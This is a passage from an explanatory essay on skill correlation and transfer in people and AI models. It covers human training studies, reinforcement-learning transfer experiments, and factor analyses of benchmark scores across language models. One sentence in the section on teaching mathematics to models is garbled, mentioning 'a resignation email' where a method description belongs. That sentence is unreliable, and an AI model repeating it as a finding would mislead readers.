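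Ackerman tested his theory on laboratory tasks that people can learn in hours, but chess masters and surgeons train for years. So the theory is better at predicting which skills become independent of general ability than at predicting how long this takes.

### Weaker correlations among high scorers

General ability could also predict skill less well among high-ability people if their scores on different mental tests correlate less with one another, as process overlap theory predicts. Spearman noticed such a pattern in the 1920s. In 1989, Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel grouped people who had taken the Wechsler intelligence tests by IQ and found that correlations between the tests were about twice as strong in the lowest group as in the highest.

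Comparing high scorers with the whole population can make it seem that tests correlate less at high ability even when they don't. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.49 in the whole population because each test correlates at 0.7 with a common factor. Among people in the top half on that factor, the correlation will be only about 0.26 because their scores on the factor vary less, but it will also be about 0.26 in the bottom half. High scorers should therefore be compared with an equally narrow band of low scorers.

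Even a fair comparison of this kind can mislead if the tests are too easy. When many able people get nearly everything right, the test can't show the differences between them, and its correlations with other tests fall. In 2013 Aja Murray and colleagues argued that such lopsided scores could create the whole effect. A 2017 meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling still found that correlations were, on average, weaker at higher ability. The pattern probably exists, but its size is uncertain.

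If the effect is real, very able people have more uneven abilities than others. An outstanding mathematics score would predict a person's verbal ability less well than the correlation in the whole population suggests. General ability would also be a poorer predictor of skill among elite performers, whose narrow range of scores already makes every correlation harder to detect.

### Predicting one person's skill

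Most of the correlations between ability and skill lie between 0.2 and 0.35, and the old estimate for work was about 0.5. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so 0.2 explains 4%, 0.3 explains 9% and 0.5 explains 25%. These percentages make the relation seem very weak, but they are hard to apply to an individual.

Take someone whose general ability is two standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 2%, and assume that ability and skill are both normally distributed. Their most likely level of skill is the correlation times two standard deviations. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which gives:

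| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely level of skill (percentile) | 66th | 73rd | 84th |
| Range with an 80% chance of including their skill (percentiles) | 20th to 95th | 27th to 97th | 46th to 98th |
| Chance of above-average skill | 66% | 74% | 88% |
| Chance of skill in the top 10% | 18% | 24% | 37% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the prediction is better than a guess, but this person's skill could still be anywhere from fairly poor to superb. They are more than twice as likely as average to be in the top 10% for skill, though they probably won't be. Comparisons between two people are even less certain. If we pick two people at random, the one with higher general ability will also be more skilled 56% of the time at a correlation of 0.2, 60% at 0.3 and 67% at 0.5.

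An employer who hires many people can still gain a good deal from a correlation of this size, because the errors in individual predictions largely cancel. With a correlation of 0.31, a firm that hires the top 10% of applicants by test score can expect them to perform 0.54 standard deviations better, on average, than the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.51, the figure is 0.90. Revising the correlation from 0.51 to 0.31 thus cuts the test's expected benefit by about 40%.

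The same figures apply when we infer general ability from skill. At a correlation of 0.3, about a quarter of people in roughly the top 2% for a skill will have below-average general ability.

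## Whether training in one skill improves others

Researchers test whether chess improves other abilities, rather than just attracting able people, by teaching it to some people and not to others, then testing everyone on something else. Psychologists use "transfer" to mean improvement on an untrained task. Near transfer is between similar tasks, such as driving two different cars, and far transfer is between dissimilar ones, such as chess and algebra.

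### What each view predicts

If training raised a single general ability by half a standard deviation, scores on every mental test should improve. A test that correlates with the ability at 0.8 should rise by 0.4 standard deviations, and a test that correlates at 0.4 should rise by 0.2.

If skill consists of knowledge specific to a field, training should help only with tasks that use the same knowledge. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) defends an old theory of this kind, in which transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common. A chess master has learned to recognise tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which do not help with learning Latin. Mutualism predicts some broader transfer. In the simulation that reproduced the human correlations, a lasting gain in one ability would eventually raise each of the others by about a sixth as much.

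A lack of transfer does not refute a general ability, because the ability may be hard to change. Height helps people play basketball and reach high shelves, but practicing basketball doesn't make anyone taller. Spearman thought that education normally had little or no effect on g. Failed transfer is therefore evidence only against a general ability that the training could raise. Wide transfer would be stronger evidence for a general ability, because purely specific skills could not produce it.

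### A few hours of memory training

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi and colleagues, 2008) provided the best-known evidence for far transfer. Young adults trained on the dual n-back, a task in which squares light up one at a time on a grid while a voice reads out letters. The player has to say when the position or the letter matches the one a certain number of steps earlier, and that number goes up as the player improves. Four groups trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, a total of three to eight hours.

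People who trained improved more on matrix tests of fluid ability than people who did not, and those who trained longer made larger gains. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that the training explained 7% of the variance in performance on the intelligence tests, which would be a remarkably large effect for eight hours of training. But the comparison groups only took the tests, so the trained groups may have done better because they expected to, or because they felt they should try harder.

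An active control group guards against this by spending the same time on another demanding activity. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes an experiment in which one group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, an active control group did 20 sessions of tracking moving objects, and a passive control group did no training. Both trained groups made large gains on their own tasks that lasted at least six months, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any other test.

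*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications and found no convincing far transfer to reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the control group was active. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports an average gain in adults' nonverbal ability of 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.15 for n-back training, but also explains why these figures are hard to trust. The five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group. In four of those studies, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's scores rose, so most of the apparent benefit came from an unexplained decline in the control group.

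Small studies are especially misleading when the true effect is small. With 20 people per group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment has only about a one in ten chance of a statistically significant result. Any significant result in the right direction would overestimate the effect at least threefold. A meta-analysis had found a small benefit of n-back training for fluid ability, but when Bogg and Lasecki (2015) re-analysed its data in *Reliable gains?*, they found that many of the studies were far too small.

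Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not find more far transfer. This is the strongest argument against Jaeggi and colleagues' explanation, because if better working memory had raised fluid ability, the studies that improved memory the most should also have found the most far transfer. Training may still raise IQ by one or two points, but nobody has shown that improved working memory is the cause.

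### Chess and music lessons

Sala and Gobet combined studies of children who had lessons in chess or music, or who did working-memory training. The outcomes were school subjects and general mental abilities. At first sight all three activities helped, and chess helped the most, by 0.34 standard deviations overall and 0.38 in mathematics. The benefits shrank when the comparison group also had something interesting to do:

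| Training | Gain compared with passive controls | Gain compared with active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, children | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, children | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, adults' nonverbal ability | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| N-back only, adults' fluid ability | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and the adult ones are from Melby-Lervåg and colleagues. For music training, the plausible range in studies with active controls is −0.07 to 0.12, so a large benefit is unlikely.

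The chess result is much less certain. It covers 24 studies and more than 5,000 pupils, but only one study had an active control group, and that study found an effect of 0.10. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* suggests that chess could raise marks without improving thinking, because most pupils were enthusiastic about chess and this may have made them keener on school in general. *Cognitive Training*, a later review, found that the few chess studies with active controls also pointed to a lack of far transfer.

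Active controls could hide real far transfer. If any demanding activity strengthens general ability, a group that learns drama instead of music will improve too, and comparing the two groups will show no difference. The experiment with three groups is evidence against this, because neither active group did better than the people who had done nothing. But it was only one experiment, with adults, and lasted just 20 sessions.

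Near transfer is more reliable. In the children's studies, working-memory training improved other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations compared with active controls. Mutualism predicts that a sixth of that gain, or 0.07, would transfer to other skills, which is close to the 0.05 that Sala and Gobet found for far transfer. These experiments rule out large general benefits from short training, but they are not precise enough to rule out the weak benefits between skills that mutualism requires.

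### A year of school

Schooling involves far more training than any of these programmes, and it does raise IQ scores. But children with higher scores also stay at school longer, which makes the effect hard to measure. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined three kinds of study that try to account for this, with over 600,000 participants.

| Design | Who is compared | IQ points per extra year |
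|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | People with the same childhood score who stayed in education for different lengths of time | 1.2 |
| Change in the law | People before and after a government made them stay at school longer | 2.1 |
| Entry date | Children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 |

The first design is the weakest because the childhood test is imperfect. Suppose that people who later go to university had an average true IQ of 110 as children, and those who don't had an average of 100. If a child from each group scored 105 on a test with a reliability of 0.8, the best estimate of true IQ is 106 for the first child and 104 for the second, because each score probably differs from the group average partly by luck. If the first child then gets four more years of education than the second, this existing two-point gap would look like a gain of half a point a year. *A formal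 model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that this problem inflates the estimate for higher education.

Changes in the law give more convincing evidence. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different places. Among more than 100,000 men tested for military service, each extra year added about 3.7 points. However, such laws only affect people who would otherwise have left school early, so the gain may not apply to everyone else. The entry-date design gives the largest estimate, but researchers have not checked whether the gains it measures last into adulthood. It does suggest that schools improve more than the skills they teach directly, since scores rose by 3.8 points on tests of other skills, compared with 6.2 points on tests of taught subjects such as reading and arithmetic.

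A rise in IQ scores could come from better general ability or from many separate improvements. Schools teach dozens of skills for hundreds of hours a year, so pupils could improve on most of an IQ test without any far transfer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell which had happened, because most of the studies they analyzed reported scores on particular tests and did not extract a general factor.

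Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether schooling improves general ability (g) or only particular skills. They studied 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area who took ten cognitive tests at about 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11. They compared three models. In the first, schooling affected the later tests only through g. In the second, it affected g and also some tests directly. In the third, it affected only particular tests. The third fitted best. Longer schooling went with better scores on seven of the tests, but had no separate link with the other three, all of which measure working memory. A rise in general ability should have improved those three as well.

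This result supports Spearman's opinion about education, but it comes from one group of people, and nobody assigned them to stay at school or leave. It also matters less to anyone who regards g as only an index, because on that view a person who improves on seven tests out of ten has raised g itself.

Learning to read may improve other abilities. Ritchie, Bates and Plomin (2014), in *Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?*, followed 1,890 pairs of identical twins from age 7 to 16. The twin who read better at one age tended to score higher on later intelligence tests, including nonverbal ones. Identical twins share their genes and usually their home, so neither can explain the difference, though an illness or a bad teacher could have held back one twin's reading first and reasoning later. If the effect is real, a plausible reason is that people use reading to learn almost everything else.

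### Teaching mathematics to language models

AI researchers can run the same kind of experiment on language models. A developer first trains a model to predict an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model, and then trains it further on chosen tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned a reward, usually for a correct answer.

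Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that did well at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other subjects. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. One copy imitated solutions by a larger model, and another learned by reinforcement. The scores are percentages:

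| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation and reinforcement both raised the model's mathematics score by about 25 points. Imitation also made the model much worse at conversation, common sense and following instructions, whereas reinforcement improved all three at least slightly. Huan and colleagues attribute this difference to how much each method changes the model. In a resignation email they asked for, imitation had changed the model's word preferences at 158 places, compared with 14 for reinforcement. The changes from imitation often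 favoured words such as "wait" and "hmm" that belong in a mathematical solution.

However, reinforcement learning in one skill does not always improve others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics data. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

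Cheng and colleagues think that reinforcement mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. If they are right, training on mathematics would help with tasks that need the strategies it makes more common and harm performance on tasks that need the ones it makes less common. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers, but those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

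### Transfer that depends on the destination

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a smaller Qwen base model by reinforcement on one subject at a time, with 5,000 problems in each. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
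|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on problems about liars improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. The puzzle scores rose by only 3.4 points, much less than a gain in general reasoning should have produced. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model's original training already included plenty of mathematics, so further training on almost anything brought the ability out.

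The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model began at about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score to 20%, still below guessing. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore only reflect learning to finish an answer in the right form. The same could be true of the large gain in planning that Huan and colleagues found.

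Training on a second subject could also reduce a model's skill in the first. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8% on the same test.

Training on code has given similarly mixed results. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks raised a model's scores on six other programming tests by 4.7 to 20 points. The evidence suggested that the gains came from better habits of finishing work rather than new knowledge of programming. This is near transfer, though such habits could help with other kinds of tasks. In *ROSS* (2026), further training on mathematics improved every measured score in programming and following instructions, while training on code changed scores in three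 mathematics contests by between −1.8 and +2.7 points. One of these contests has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points and the changes could easily be noise.

Learning how to learn may improve other skills more than practising a particular subject does. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to consult a textbook while proving theorems, and also became better at finding information and, by 4.5 points, at reasoning with specialist knowledge supplied to them. Models that practised the same proofs with a fixed selection of passages did worse than the untrained model at finding information. The gains were small and did not appear on every kind of task, but they fit Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one.

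### Where people and models differ

In both people and models, training helps most with similar tasks, and impressive gains on very different tasks can shrink when examined more closely. But the human and AI evidence is hard to compare, because human effects are measured in standard deviations across people and AI effects in percentage points on a test. The human reviews also average over thousands of people, whereas an AI experiment usually follows one or two models. Results from Qwen and Gemma differed so often that a result from one of them is more like a case study than a general finding about language models.

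Models can also lose abilities in ways that people don't. A person who studies algebra for a year doesn't become unable to answer simple questions in conversation. In a model, new training changes the same numerical settings that older skills depend on, so improving one skill can weaken another. A theory in which training raises one general ability can't explain such losses, and neither can mutualism in its simplest form, where abilities only help one another.

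It is also unclear which tasks are far apart for a model. Chess and Latin have little in common for a human learner, but a model may solve both mathematics and medical problems by the same method, writing out intermediate steps. The teacher also matters. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models practised on programming or science questions while a stronger model corrected them, and they generally improved at mathematics. The choice of teacher made more difference than the subject of the questions. The small models had gained mathematical ability from the teacher through lessons on other subjects, so the result is weak evidence on whether skill at programming itself improves mathematics.

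Most of the AI experiments lack an equivalent of the active control group. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on mathematics and reward another only for ending with a clear answer in the requested form, whether or not the answer is correct. If both copies then improved equally at science and planning, the mathematics would have contributed nothing. If the copy trained on mathematics improved more, in several families of models, that would be good evidence that learning mathematics had improved their other skills.

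## Whether AI systems have a general factor

Training experiments follow one or two models as they change. Researchers can also compare many finished models, as Spearman compared pupils, to see whether models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at reading and programming too. They treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, then use factor analysis to extract a general factor from the scores.

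Unlike people, many AI models are slightly altered copies of the same model, so a list of a thousand models contains far fewer than a thousand independent cases. Later models are also usually better at everything, which can make unrelated abilities correlate. Similarly, a school that tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together would find a strong correlation between spelling and the long jump, because older children do better at both.

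### An early result from 591 models

Ilić and Gignac took their data in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-copies and withdrawn models, which cut the list from 3,862 to 591. Their twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores.

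They had expected four group factors below the general factor, one for each kind of test, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single group factor, for knowledge and reading together, fitted acceptably. The three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test. A set of algebra and statistics questions correlated most strongly with the general factor, at 0.96.

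The average correlation of 0.73 is well above the human figure of 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests contained far more questions than a person could sit through, which reduces measurement error. But measurement error can't explain the whole difference, because the Wechsler tests have an average reliability of 0.88, and correcting a correlation of 0.50 for that would raise it only to 0.57. The choice of tests also matters, because none of the twelve was spatial, but even the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

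Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, which had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, the numerical settings that a model adjusts during training. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Size had hardly any linear relation to the knowledge and reading factor, with a correlation of 0.11.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. They cite a challenge that Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed giving computers new IQ tests and, in the harder version, not letting programmers add any data or methods afterwards. The twelve benchmarks did not meet these conditions. Many of their questions were public, so a model could score well across the benchmarks because its training data included those questions.

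### Krakauer's 39 models

Krakauer used fewer but better-known models, 39 major releases from GPT-2 in 2019 through late 2025. He collected their scores on 14 benchmarks, mostly from the developers' own reports. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because early models predate the newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting the older ones. Only 19 models have scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

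The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in those five benchmarks. Much of this could have been because later models were better at everything, since release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. To remove the trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations were still positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. These percentages imply that the average correlation fell from about 0.88 to 0.71. So a model that scored above the trend in programming usually did so in science too.

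Krakauer also claims that the general factor has weakened. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance in the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers taking different approaches, such as training some models specially for code, after a period when everyone simply built larger models.

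### Did the factor really weaken?

Each of those two figures comes from seven models. They imply average correlations of 0.89 and 0.72, a difference of 0.17. If all pairs of benchmarks correlate equally, the standard error of that difference is about 0.15, so chance could easily have produced it.

Even if the fall is real, it need not mean that models became more specialised. The time trend must have strengthened the earlier correlations more, because by Krakauer's dates the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six. Krakauer argues that the trend hardly matters within a period because each lasts only a few months, but scores in competition mathematics rose by 34 points a year.

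The later models may also have been more alike in overall ability, which would weaken the correlations through range restriction. If their overall ability varied a little over half as much as in the earlier period, that alone would lower the average correlation from 0.89 to 0.72. Ceilings on the benchmarks make this quite likely. The average score rose from 59% in the earlier period to 80% in the later one, and Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once the best ones pass about 90%.

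For four models released after September 2024, he reports that the first component's share of the variance fell to 64% on four benchmarks and that a second factor may have appeared. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on the same benchmarks, the share reached 64% about one time in twenty, and it would do so more often with only four models.

Krakauer's eigenvalue of 1.88 for the second factor is also too high. The eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4, and the first factor accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44 for all the others. In each of the seven analyses that had enough models for the shuffling test, only the first component passed. Krakauer accepts that the evidence for the second factor is only suggestive.

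His evidence for specialisation beneath the general factor has a different problem. After he subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that improving one ability weakens another.

But the subtraction itself makes the correlations negative. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its five standardised scores. The five differences then add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the differences have the same variance on every benchmark, their average correlation is −0.25 for any set of models.

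Some groups of benchmarks may still be real. With the time trend removed but the general factor left in, arithmetic correlated at 0.90 with programming, and competition mathematics correlated at 0.86 with science. Arithmetic and science correlated at only 0.47. Krakauer's data therefore support a strong general factor with some narrower groups of benchmarks beneath it, but they don't establish that the general factor has declined.

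### One index for every model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so the index links models through the benchmarks they share. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, all three can go on the same scale. Models score higher if they do better on harder benchmarks.

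A single scale makes sense only if benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order, and they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If coding and mathematics were largely separate abilities, that gap should be much wider. However, Epoch AI warns that including models with a wide range of release dates raises these correlations, just as including pupils with a wide range of ages would raise the correlations between test scores in a school.

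Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first principal component accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores. Krakauer's figure was 90%, but this share falls as more benchmarks are included, even if the average correlation between them stays the same. Half of the variance implies an average correlation of 0.49 if there were 39 benchmarks, the number then in the index, or 0.47 if there were 20. Both are close to the human figure. The benchmarks were more varied than those in the other studies, and included understanding videos and operating a computer. The result is approximate because many scores were missing and Epoch AI estimated them from similar cases.

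A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks with software but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were from OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later found a similar pattern by comparing Claude models' general index with separate indices for the two subjects. The advantage in software engineering has lasted through most generations, but the gap in mathematics may be closing, as it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

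### Larger and newer sets of models

Other researchers have also found a dominant factor, but they disagree about how many smaller ones accompany it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variance and no others were needed. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single general factor, with some exceptions. For example, models that did well on a test of common sense did worse than the factor predicted on a test of avoiding popular falsehoods.

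Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a much larger set of 4,395 freely available models, all tested on the same 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. The average rank correlation between puzzles was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of puzzles became slightly negative.

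A comparison with random data suggested five factors, or six after the adjustment for size. In a standard factor model, one of the five accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared. When Kearns let model size influence the factors directly and allowed for scores levelling off, two large factors appeared instead, accounting for 41% and 36%. He also describes a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. The number of factors depends on the models, tests and method used, but positive correlations appear in every study.

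These studies used different methods and different numbers of tests, so the table shows each average correlation as the share of the variance that a first principal component would explain if there were five tests.

| Data | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share with five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 0.71 | 77% |
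| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | about 0.75 | 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 78% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 71% |
| Kearns, model size removed | 4,395 | 19 | 0.48 | 58% |
| Epoch AI | not given | up to 39 | about 0.48 | 58% |
| People, diverse mental tests | | | 0.45 to 0.50 | 56 to 60% |

About half of the gap between Krakauer's 90% and Ilić and Gignac's 66% disappears in the table, because the 66% came from factor analysis rather than principal components. With the time trend removed, the two results are nearly identical. The general factor in AI systems is therefore at least about as strong as the human one on these tests, and probably stronger when the tests are mostly verbal and mathematical. How much stronger depends on whether the effects of size and release date count as part of the factor.

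### Why the scores rise together

The correlations must come from differences between models, such as their size or the amount and quality of their training data. Nearly all of these models use the same basic design, the transformer, and learn from much the same internet text. These shared features can't explain the correlations by themselves, because something identical in every model can't make one model score higher than another. But a shared design might explain why one difference between models affects so many tasks at once.

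Size is the easiest difference between models to measure, and Kearns regards the dominant factor as largely a proxy for it. His results only partly support this, since the average correlation was still 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. Some of the remaining correlation may also be due to scale, because models with the same number of parameters can train on very different amounts of text.

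But size and general ability could both explain why larger models are better at everything, because size may give them a general ability. If it does, removing the effect of size also removes part of that ability. Similarly, cars with larger engines usually accelerate faster and can pull heavier trailers. Removing the effect of engine size would weaken the correlation between acceleration and pulling power, even though the engine causes both.

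Developers might also produce a general factor by improving many skills at once. Suppose three companies have budgets of 10, 20 and 30 million pounds. Each divides its budget equally between programming, mathematics and translation, and training in one skill does nothing for the others. The richest company has the best model at all three skills, and the poorest has the worst. The correlations between skills are perfect, even though the models have no general ability.

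Epoch AI calls this possibility the "contingent" world, and contrasts it with a "deep" world in which one underlying ability determines how well a model does at unrelated tasks. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. "Claudiness" is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which is somewhat better evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if all skills improved together.

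Other evidence suggests that AI systems do have some common ability. Language models trained only to predict ordinary web text overtook many programs that specialists had built for single language tasks. When Huan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics alone, it also improved at programming and science, although other models gave mixed results. The most likely explanation is that large-scale training on text improves many skills together, and developers then train separately for further gains in the skills they care about. How much each contributes is unknown.

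Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions no model has seen. In the deep world, models with a high general score should do well on it. In the contingent world they might not, because no developer would have worked on that skill. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. People also pay more attention to a new benchmark if the best models fail it, so well-known benchmarks may be a biased sample.

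### Even correlations, uneven abilities

A general factor describes how models differ from one another. It does not show whether any one model is equally good at different things. In this invented example, three models take three tests:

| Model | Reading | Programming | Remembering last week's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 1% |
| B | 80% | 65% | 2% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 3% |

Every correlation is 1, so the first component accounts for all of the variance. Yet even the best model has almost no memory of last week. The low scores don't affect the general factor because calculating a correlation begins by subtracting each test's average. This removes the difference between 90% and 3%, leaving model C above average on all three tests.

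Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If every model scored zero on a memory test, the scores would have no variance, so the analyst would have to leave the test out, and the general factor would look just as strong without it. This is a practical problem, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Systems can also perform fairly evenly across tasks without having a general factor, as when three systems each score 99% on a different task and 90% on the other two.

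### Measuring generality in one system

Raw percentages don't show whether a single system's abilities are uneven either, because a score of 90% on one test and 3% on another may only mean that the second test was much harder. In 2021 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for difficulty and doesn't require comparing the system with others. By their definition, a system is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one.

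The calculation starts with a difficulty, h, for each question. Let ψ(h) be the fraction of questions at difficulty h that the system answers correctly. Then:

- capability, C, is the area under the curve of ψ(h);
- H is the average difficulty of the questions the system gets right;
- spread is √(C × (2H − C));
- generality is 1 divided by the spread.

A system that gets everything right up to difficulty C and nothing beyond it has successes with an average difficulty of C/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If a system succeeds on hard questions but fails on easy ones, H rises without C rising, so the spread grows and generality falls.

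Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions at every difficulty from 0 to 10. Three systems each answer half of them correctly:

| Correct answers | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 5, none above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| All up to 2.5, half from 2.5 to 7.5, none above | 5 | 3.125 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

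The last system might be one that, on a test with equal amounts of algebra and geometry, solves the hardest algebra problems and fails the easiest geometry ones. The measure detects this split without anyone having to sort the questions by subject, which is useful when nobody knows how a machine's abilities divide up.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on people and machines. In a maze test taken by 496 people, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. Generality and capability were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series built on such steps and failed easy series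 of other kinds.

The measure also needs a wide range of questions, including very easy ones. Test designers usually leave these out because they don't help rank anyone, but the measure should detect a system that fails them.

A model's measured generality can depend on the choice of difficulty scale. For most people, remembering the subject of last week's conversation is easier than writing a program. If difficulty is based on what people find hard, model C in the invented example fails easy questions and passes hard ones, so its generality is low. But if difficulty is based on how often AI systems fail, the memory questions are among the hardest, and model C looks much more general with the same answers.

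## What a failed correspondence would mean for AI tests and for defining AGI

How well a benchmark average predicts performance on tasks outside the benchmark depends on how strongly the scores correlate. Suppose that ten tests and an eleventh, untried one all correlate with one another at r. The average of the ten then correlates with the eleventh at

r / √((1 + 9r) / 10).

This comes to 0.82 if r is 0.7, 0.63 if r is 0.45, and 0.23 if r is 0.1. The correspondence between skills is therefore a matter of degree, but its consequences are clearest in the extreme cases.

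### Four cases

Skills could go together in people but not in machines, or the reverse.

| In people | In machines | What a benchmark average supports | Is "human-level" one level? | Definitions of AGI that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Predictions about similar untested tasks | For people, yes; for a machine, only if its strengths are in human proportions | All the main ones |
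| Holds | Fails | Claims about the tested tasks | For people, yes; for a machine, no | A pass mark on every ability; learning, tested on each kind of task; paid work |
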